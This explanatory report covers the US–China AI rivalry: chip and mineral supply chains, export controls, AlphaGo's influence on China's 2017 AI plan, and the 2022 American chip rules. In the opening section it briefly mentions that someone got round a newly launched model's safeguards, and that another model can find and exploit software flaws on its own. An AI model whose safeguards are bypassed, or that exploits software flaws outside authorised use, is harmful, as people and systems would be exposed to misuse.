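# The AI rivalry between the United States and China and the diplomacy around it

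## What the United States and China are competing over

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Since the late 2010s, both governments have treated leadership in AI as a source of military, economic and political power. Each uses access to technology, rules about it and talks on it to gain influence over the other and over third countries, a practice known as technology diplomacy. Their most powerful tools are American controls on computer chips and Chinese controls on minerals.

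A trade truce reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 has kept these controls from escalating. It expires in January 2027, and the two presidents' summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 ended without an extension. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expects supply chains to be the main battleground from now on, as he argued in The Straits Times' *The chip war's next battleground* (2026). Recent American documents often use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", without implying more-than-human ability. President Trump ordered the change in September 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

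### Why governments want to lead

Armed forces want AI partly to analyse intelligence. Drones, satellites and intercepted messages produce far more material than analysts can look at, and software can pick out details such as a vehicle that has moved. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Commanders also want programs that combine reports from many sensors and propose a response faster than a human staff could. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without an operator, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon.

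Outsiders can rarely judge how well such systems perform. Cyber operations are easier to assess, because in the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users a model, Mythos, that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, called the result "one-way transparency", meaning that Americans could see China's weak points but not the reverse, in a remark quoted in Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then began to worry about their telephone networks and logistics systems. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI security that treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack, according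 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Economic hopes for AI are just as large. Trump tied American leadership to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" in his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). American companies already earn most of the money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Chinese policy puts more emphasis on getting AI used. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of more than 70% "penetration" of AI devices and applications across the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are vague and hard to measure, as Rhodium Group notes, but they show where the government expects the gains to come from.

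The two countries also compete for influence abroad. A country that runs its ports or ministries on a foreign company's model depends on that company and on the government that regulates it. In 2026, days after the launch of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, somebody discovered a way round its safeguards, and an export control measure forced Anthropic to shut off access for every user. Chinese developers mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so nobody can withdraw the copies people already have. Chinese models made up 41% of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing open-weight models, against 31% for American ones. Rhodium Group infers that Chinese planners hope users of a free model will move on to Chinese devices and data centres. Those users may not, because changing models is far easier than changing hardware.

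### The supply chain, step by step

To design an AI chip, engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialist software and license ready-made blocks of circuitry known as core IP. The United States and its allies hold 95% of the core IP market, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. One American designer, Nvidia, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute (the computing power used to train and run models), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China also has able designers. The most important is Huawei, the telecoms company, but its strongest chip of 2026 does only about half the arithmetic of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, by Epoch AI's comparison. Software and designs cross borders more easily than machines, so governments may find chip design the hardest step to control in the long run.

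Nvidia owns no chip factories. Fabrication, the making of the silicon itself, happens mostly in Taiwan, where Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors. China's best chip manufacturer, SMIC, works at 7 nm and fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC also has more than 11 times as much capacity below 7 nm as SMIC and Huawei have at 7 nm. China does much better in older kinds of chip, which run motors, sensors and power supplies. Its share of world production of these chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025.

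The most valuable step in chip production takes place in Taiwan, which neither rival controls but Beijing claims. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in the DigiChina forum that Trump cannot reduce support for Taiwan without endangering America's AI plans. Feifei Hung was less optimistic in the same forum, arguing that Taiwan will have less room to maneuver with both governments if China needs its chips less and Washington treats its security as negotiable.

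SMIC lags largely because export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China. Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines (Caixin Global, *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge*, 2026). Without them, SMIC has to build up fine patterns in several passes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade. ASML still sells older machines in China, which accounted for 33% of its revenue in 2025 and is expected to account for about 20% in 2026. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* describes its Chinese DUV business as stronger than anticipated. Foreign firms still hold roughly three quarters of the Chinese market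 for chipmaking tools, but the five largest Chinese toolmakers have been growing 36% a year while sales by the five leading foreign ones have slipped.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the component that limits Huawei most. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls closed that market. Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026,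 and the figure could stay near 1% through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese memory.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a Chinese government project to raise the country's computing capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, by 2025.

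China has the advantage in electricity. Rhodium Group calculates that by 2030 it could power 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the projected American total. Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, so with them China could power the equivalent of only around 110 gigawatts. That would still match the United States in computing capacity, if China could make the chips. The gap is much smaller in AI models than in chips, and Chinese models have been three to fourteen months behind American ones since 2023.

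The positions reverse at the bottom of the chain, in minerals, where China leads. It was the largest producer of 39 of the 77 mineral commodities in the U.S. Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), which uses 2023 data. Its share of the world's mineral deposits is considerably smaller, so its lead comes mainly from decades of building mines and refineries. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic materials that Rhodium Group examined. Rare earths are metals used in the powerful magnets inside motors, robots and chipmaking tools. Chinese mines produced 270,000 tonnes of them in 2025 and American mines 51,000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). China also accounts for 99% of primary production of gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Gallium*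 (2026).

*New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that a little over 5% of the equipment and materials going to American chipmakers comes from China. That share understates their dependence, because a factory stops if it lacks even one cheap ingredient, and a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open.

### Weaponised interdependence

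The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) gave this sort of leverage its usual name in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that newcomers to an economic network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and that the best-connected members learn faster than the others, so over time most traffic runs through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, not statecraft, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or to shut an adversary out (the chokepoint effect). The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everyone.

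Besides owning the hub, the state needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman tested this on two cases. In SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, the United States and its European allies could watch and exclude others as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, American agencies could watch others but lacked the domestic laws and institutions to cut other countries off.

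Farrell and Newman did not use chips as a case study, but chips fit their idea of a chokepoint well, since one company makes EUV machines and three make HBM. Only some minerals fit, because Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell. That would leave out much ordinary mining, but a metal with 99% of its production in one country is plainly a chokepoint.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed the older view that dependence runs in both directions and that lopsided networks even out as new hubs appear. The rivalry partly supports that view. Each government now holds something the other needs, and Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, thinks both have pushed that advantage too far, because every control invites retaliation, and private firms and allies bear the harm. Analysts also disagree about how long the chokepoints will last. Epoch AI finds China 2.7 times as exposed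 to a shock in chip supply as the United States. Rhodium Group agrees that the American side leads in chips but notes that this lead depends on a coalition of Dutch, Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese and American firms, whereas China is the only country with a credible path to supplying the whole chain alone. These assessments could both be right over different periods, and Farrell and Newman themselves claimed only that such networks resist change in the short to medium term.

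### How the controls work

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the relevant controls. A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS, naming the buyer and the intended use, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The applications also give the government some information about who is buying what. In January 2026, BIS began case-by-case review of applications to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

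The Entity List restricts exports by customer. Once BIS names a foreign organisation, suppliers need a licence to send it even goods that anyone else could buy freely, and officials often start from a presumption of refusal. BIS listed Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of storage chips, in 2022. The company suffered badly but recovered, and by early 2026 it had 13% of the world market for those chips.

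Neither tool would cover a Taiwanese factory selling a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer. BIS restricts such sales through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology or tools. TSMC cannot run its factories without equipment from America and its allies, and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* treats this dependence as decisive. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. The rule lets Washington cut off access to a foreign chipmaker, at least while its allies cooperate.

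China's counterpart is a licensing system run by its Ministry of Commerce, which can approve, delay or refuse applications to export listed goods. The ministry began requiring licenses for gallium exports in August 2023, and the government banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024. In October 2025 the ministry claimed authority over some goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths, closely copying the American method.

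### From cooperation to rivalry, 2015–2019

In 2015 the two economies were still becoming more integrated. Microsoft ran one of its best research laboratories in Beijing, and that September Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* points out that Chinese leaders already saw advanced chips as a strategic weakness. In May 2015 the State Council published Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten industries, with the goal of producing 70% of core components and materials domestically by 2025. The same year Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy, under which companies, universities and the armed forces were supposed to share technology. American officials concluded from the two policies that the army might end up using chips sold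 to civilian laboratories. Chinese officials answered that every country has an industrial policy, and they stopped promoting the Made in China 2025 slogan after the Trump administration used it to justify tariffs in 2018. How much technology military-civil fusion transferred is still disputed.

The cases of two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE and Huawei, then showed what American controls could do. ZTE had shipped American equipment to Iran, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty and accepted a penalty of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. Trump relented after an appeal from Xi, and BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and replace its board. Canadian police arrested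 Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in December 2018, and in May 2019 BIS put the company and 68 affiliates on the Entity List. Huawei lost Google's services on its new phones, but it was harder to stop than ZTE because it was larger, had stockpiles and its own chip designers, and could still use TSMC as a manufacturer until the rule change of 2020. In October 2019 BIS listed 28 more Chinese organisations over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, three of China's best-known AI companies.

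## AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan for AI

AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player, in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI by 2030. Ministries in Beijing had been writing AI into their plans since before the first match, and they were also studying what the American government was doing. AlphaGo probably did help the Chinese scientists and officials who wanted a national plan. Many authors nonetheless describe the plan as a response to AlphaGo, which they call China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a national effort in 1957.

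The rival behind AlphaGo is harder to identify than the one behind Sputnik in 1957. DeepMind, the laboratory that built AlphaGo, is in London, but the American company Google bought it in 2014. No government had asked for the program.

### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In principle, a computer could find the best move by following every sequence of moves to the end of the game. The number of sequences is roughly $b^d$, where $b$ is the number of legal moves in a typical position and $d$ is the length of a game. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put $b$ at about 35 and $d$ at about 80 for chess, against 250 and 150 for Go. This gives around $10^{123}$ sequences for chess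 and $10^{360}$ for Go.

No computer can search chess or Go completely, so Go's size was only part of the problem. A traditional chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula written by experts, based on factors such as the pieces on the board and the safety of the king. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion this way in 1997. Nobody managed to write a good formula for Go, where all the stones are alike and a stone's worth depends on shapes that may not matter until a hundred moves later. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many quick games from it and counting the wins. They reached the level of a strong amateur, and beating a professional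 seemed at least ten years away.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo made the search manageable with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can ignore most of the 250 options. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

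DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate people, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. The network picked the same move as the human expert 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network through reinforcement learning. The copy played against older versions of itself, and after each game the training software made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

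The value network was harder to train. The team first used complete human games, but neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised who had won. DeepMind then had the program play 30 million new games against itself and took one position from each. After that the network did almost as well on new positions as on those it had learned from.

In a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with tree search. Starting from the current position $s$, it followed a line of play by choosing at each step the move $a$ with the highest value of

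$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the lines AlphaGo had already tried through that move, $P$ is the move's probability from the policy network, and $N$ is the number of times the search had already tried it. The bonus $u$ steers the search towards moves an expert might choose, and it shrinks with each visit so that the search also tries other moves. When the search reached a new position, the program scored it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast, rough game played to the end. It then updated the averages along the whole line and started again. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. The network that imitated people guided this search better than the self-taught copy, even though the copy was stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider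 a wider range of promising moves, whereas the self-taught network had learned to concentrate on one.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. It was the first program to beat a professional in the full game without a handicap. The version that played him ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips.

DeepMind's next system, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It started with random moves and used a single network both to suggest moves and to judge positions. Training adjusted the network to predict the results of its own searches and the winner of each game. A better network produced better searches, which produced better training data. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that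 had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. It used four of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, while its opponent used 48.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against it. Those four hours required an enormous amount of computing, since 5,000 TPUs were generating the practice games. Both papers appeared after the State Council published its plan, so only the original AlphaGo can have influenced the plan.

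### The matches in Seoul and Wuzhen

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, lost to AlphaGo four games to one. The match was a much bigger event in China than in the United States, though the exact size of its Chinese audience is unknown. Google said 60 million people in China watched online, according to the Associated Press report *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (McDonald, 2017). That would be about one in twelve of the country's internet users. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, wrote in an excerpt from *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China watched. He gives no source for the number, which may include television viewers.

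By January 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so Ke Jie, who was 19, had little chance when Google invited him to a three-game match that May. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind had built the program to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, so the score doesn't mean that the game was close. Afterwards Ke compared AlphaGo to a "Go god". He lost the second game two days later and resigned the third on 27 May.

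Most people in China could not watch the match. Shortly before the first game, the authorities told the media that it "may not be broadcast live in any form", including through text commentary, the news agency AFP reported in *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017). The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* reports that some streaming sites got round the ban by copying the moves onto their own boards, and suggests that the government feared a blow to national pride.

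Google's involvement may have been a greater embarrassment than Ke's defeat. The company had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking, and it now wanted to return. Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017) reports that Chinese officials watched the first game with Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet. Mcdonald noticed that Chinese news reports announced Ke's defeat but never named Google. That fits embarrassment over Google better than embarrassment over the loss, although censorship orders are secret and no official has given a reason.

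### What the State Council planned

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and set goals for three dates. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives them as follows, with the industry figures as minimums.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
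|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies at a world-leading level | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. Ding (2018) explains in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the figures refer to gross output, which includes sales from one company to another and is therefore larger than the industry's contribution to GDP. He starts from a market research estimate of 15 billion yuan for the core industry in 2017, so the State Council wanted it to grow tenfold in three years. He also warns that the line between "core" and "related" is unclear. Core AI seems to mean general-purpose products such as chips and image recognition software, while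 related industries include smart cars and robots.

Much of the document lists things that AI might improve, from fish farms and courts to the care of old people. Some of it concerns political control. The State Council expected AI to detect changes in "group cognition" early and to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. It also acknowledged China's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results, top researchers and high-end chips. That October, the science ministry announced a project to build AI chips with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40, according to Ding.

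The military passages are short. The State Council wanted AI to strengthen national defence as well as the economy, and it gave one section to the existing strategy of military-civil fusion. Universities, companies and arms makers were to keep in regular contact, use common standards and pass technology in both directions. The State Council's most specific request was for AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment". "Military deduction" is a literal translation of a Chinese term for war games and simulations. The section names no weapon and sets no budget or deadline. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, thought that foreign readers paid too much attention to the military side, which was one of many aims, along with others such as containing healthcare costs in an ageing country.

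### Did AlphaGo cause the plan?

The claim that AlphaGo led to the plan can mean that there would have been no such plan without the matches, or only that it would have come later or been less ambitious. People who already wanted a plan may also have used the matches to justify it.

The best evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan comes from two professors who advised the government on it and spoke anonymously to The New York Times in 2017. By Ding's account, they called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Quartz reported the same interview more cautiously, saying the Go defeats "played a role". An August 2017 article on the website of the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2017), also relies on the two professors, so these accounts amount to one piece of evidence. The professors were in a position to know, but academics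 stood to gain from a large research programme, and a foreign shock helps justify funding one.

Kai-Fu Lee's book made the phrase famous. Lee wrote that China caught "artificial-intelligence fever" overnight after the Seoul match, although he conceded that the excitement was not quite as great as the American reaction to Sputnik. He knows and invests in Chinese start-ups, so his account is better evidence about investors than about ministries. Even among investors, the boom probably began before the match, since Ding cites figures showing that more Chinese AI companies appeared in 2014–2016 than in all the years before.

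Lee also noted that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's last game, and a Star Tribune review of his book dates the Sputnik moment to the day of that game. That date is almost certainly too late. The State Council finished the text on 8 July, six weeks after the game, and a document that touches nearly every ministry takes longer than that to draft and agree. Before the plan was public, the two professors had told The New York Times that a national push was in preparation, in a report the Coalition for Prosperous America reposted as *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?*. In February 2017 the government had added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, to its science megaprojects, which bring substantial funding. That spring, Premier Li Keqiang mentioned AI in his annual report for the first time.

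The Seoul match is a more plausible cause, because it took place 16 months before the 2017 plan. But Chinese policy was already moving towards AI by then. Made in China 2025 covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing, and the Internet Plus programme of 2015 led to a three-year AI plan by four agencies in May 2016. That plan came only two months after the Seoul match, so officials had probably started on it before Lee Sedol played. In Ding's view, the State Council formalised an existing interest in AI and signalled that it was now a national priority. Local governments were also acting before the 2017 plan came out. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier.

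The list of megaprojects also gives reason to doubt that AlphaGo changed minds immediately. When the government first announced the list in July 2016, four months after the Seoul match, its 15 entries included robotics and big data but not AI. Officials added AI seven months later, after the Obama administration had published three reports on the subject, the first in October 2016. Ding notes that some analysts found similarities between these reports and the Chinese plan, and Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* describes the reports as the second event, after AlphaGo, that set off China's plans. The opening chapter of the State Council's plan supports this reading, as it cites the AI strategies of other developed countries as a reason to act and does not mention Go.

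The case for the American reports has weaknesses too. It rests partly on a jump in searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, after the reports came out. Searches jumped even more after AlphaGo's victory, and in any case they measure public curiosity. Ding also warns of "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that other people interpret events as we would.

The analysts at DigiChina explained the plan without mentioning AlphaGo. Creemers called it "not a moonshot" and compared it to a child's list for Santa Claus. In his account, Chinese planners identify the main problem of the age, break it into smaller ones and then look to technology for solutions, as they had long done with the internet. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the Ministry of Science and Technology behind the plan. The ministry was losing influence, and the plan placed a new AI office inside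 it. Other ministries fought back, and in the end 15 offices shared the work. This explains why the plan covers so much and who was to run it, but it explains less well why AI in particular rose so quickly in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo may have made a difference there.

So AlphaGo did not strictly cause the plan. It may well have sped up the plan, but only records of the drafting could show by how much. There is firmer evidence that people used AlphaGo to justify spending. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a leader of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told China's legislators that DeepMind owed AlphaGo to years of basic research, to argue that such research is the foundation of the field (Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, examined Chinese policy documents and news reports and found that international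 investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar ways. The story that China must catch up quickly was useful to both.

### What Chinese officers learned from a game

AlphaGo's influence is easiest to see in the Chinese armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, wrote that it usually learns from other countries' wars but in AI had learned from a game. In April 2016, a month after the Seoul match, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, attended a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making.

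AlphaGo suggested to some PLA strategists that AI could do more than steer drones or sort through images. It might also do a commander's job of weighing up a complicated situation and choosing a plan, perhaps better than a human. Some expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when fighting would become too fast for people to follow. An army that still required a human to approve each decision would then be at a disadvantage. Kania worried that the PLA might therefore be more willing than the American armed forces to give up human control. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), she added that the PLA had no official AI strategy yet and that its officers probably disagreed with one another.

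But Go is a poor model of war. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games and know for certain who won each one. AlphaGo's training relied on all of this. A commander has incomplete and sometimes false reports, faces an enemy who breaks rules, and has few past wars to learn from.

In September 2017 China held its first national forum on AI and war-gaming, where an AI system named Prophet 1.0 made its debut, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*. PLA researchers hope that simulations will train officers who have never been in combat. They also hope to use the data for a future "command brain", though a program trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that the researchers consider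 a command brain a distant prospect because the software is unreliable, trustworthy data are scarce and the political risks are high.

The PLA also had American models in AI. In 2014, well over a year before the Seoul match, the Pentagon announced the Third Offset, a strategy for staying ahead of rivals through new technology. According to Ding, the PLA responded by putting more money into AI. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* likewise traces the PLA's first ideas about AI in war to its close study of American programmes. Chinese military authors have not settled on removing people from command, at least in print. According to a count published by War on the Rocks, the number of articles on AI and command in which they insist on the human commander's final authority rose from 45 to 153.

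### The Sputnik story in America

American journalists took up the phrase as soon as the plan appeared. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the "Go debacle" had given China its Sputnik moment. Within months, Americans were describing the Chinese plan as the shock their own country needed. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, who also chaired a Pentagon advisory board, told a conference in Washington that China meant to catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. An article on the Council on Foreign Relations website argued that China had learned from AlphaGo that AI would decide economic and military superiority and that it was behind. The article also criticised the Trump administration's response.

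Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication, and describes how technology companies then began to cite Chinese competition when they wanted to avoid regulation. Whether there is a race is a separate question. In early 2018, Ding tried to measure the gap between the two countries with an index of chips, data, research and commercial activity, and found that China had about half of America's overall capability. He called this a rough first estimate, but it gave little reason to think that China was about to win.

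The comparison with 1957 is also flawed because the Soviet state built Sputnik in secret, whereas DeepMind published AlphaGo's design in the journal *Nature* six weeks before the Seoul match, where any Chinese engineer could read it. Commentators were still using the phrase "Sputnik moment" in 2025, this time for the American reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### How the targets have fared

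By official figures, China met the plan's 2025 target for the core AI industry two years early. In July 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the industry's size at 500 billion yuan, above the target of 400 billion. This is 33 times the 2017 estimate that Ding used, and the increase probably reflects a broader definition of AI as well as growth. The targets for related industries are even harder to check, because a ministry can count almost any product with some AI in it. The goal of having initial AI regulations by 2025 was easier to meet. In August 2023 China brought in rules for generative AI services, which require security assessments for some of them.

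The plan's technical goals are vague, and at least one was easy to meet. The State Council wanted some Chinese technologies to reach a world-leading level by 2025, but it claimed in the same document that China already led the world in speech and image recognition. China has still made real progress since then. The World Economic Forum (2025) judged that DeepSeek's models performed on a par with American ones, and in some cases better, despite American export controls.

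The goal for 2030 is much more demanding, because China still trails the United States in its best models and, by a much wider margin, in compute. The State Council named high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, and they are still China's main constraint.

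## The American chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS, the American export control agency, began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Earlier American controls had mostly targeted particular organisations, such as ZTE and Huawei, but the new ones applied to the whole country. BIS tightened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024, after suppliers and Chinese buyers found legal ways round them.

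The controls have sharply limited the number of AI chips that China can make or buy. They have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who used to prefer foreign products. Analysts disagree about which effect will matter more in the end.

### Why the Biden administration acted

Three weeks before the rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States could no longer follow a "sliding scale" approach of staying only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he argued that it must instead keep "as large of a lead as possible". He said Russia was putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment because of sanctions, and concluded that export controls could wear an adversary down over time as well as deny it particular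 goods.

Controls were one part of the strategy. Congress had just approved $52 billion for American chip factories and research, and Sullivan also wanted to attract foreign scientists and work more closely with allies. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, described the same plan at Brookings (2022) a week before the rules appeared. By then BIS had written privately to Nvidia and its competitor AMD, telling them they needed a licence to sell their best AI chips to China.

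BIS gave narrower reasons than Sullivan. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it cited the State Council's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but wrote mostly about weapons and surveillance. It argued that Chinese forces were using advanced computing to make faster decisions and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Existing limits on what Americans could do for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if they knew about the military purpose. Military-civil fusion made that purpose hard to discover, so BIS now required a licence for certain work even when the chips' intended use was unknown.

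The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of defending its "sci-tech hegemony", and in December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Sullivan's speech gives the accusation some support. A country that wants the largest possible lead in a technology that nearly every industry uses will hold back its rival's civilian companies too, even if it is mainly worried about the rival's army.

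### What the rules covered

Under the 2022 rules, BIS normally refuses licences for advanced AI chips and for computers that contain them. BIS also wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule so that the limits would apply to the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia.

The controls on chipmaking were broader. BIS required a licence to export certain advanced machines anywhere in China. It also required one for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help a factory in China make advanced chips. The rule covered factories making processors at 16 or 14 nm or below, and set separate limits for two kinds of memory. BIS promised to judge applications case by case if the factory belonged to an American or allied company, which mattered to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC because all three had plants in China.

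The rules also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, even if they were only repairing a foreign machine with no American parts. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory.

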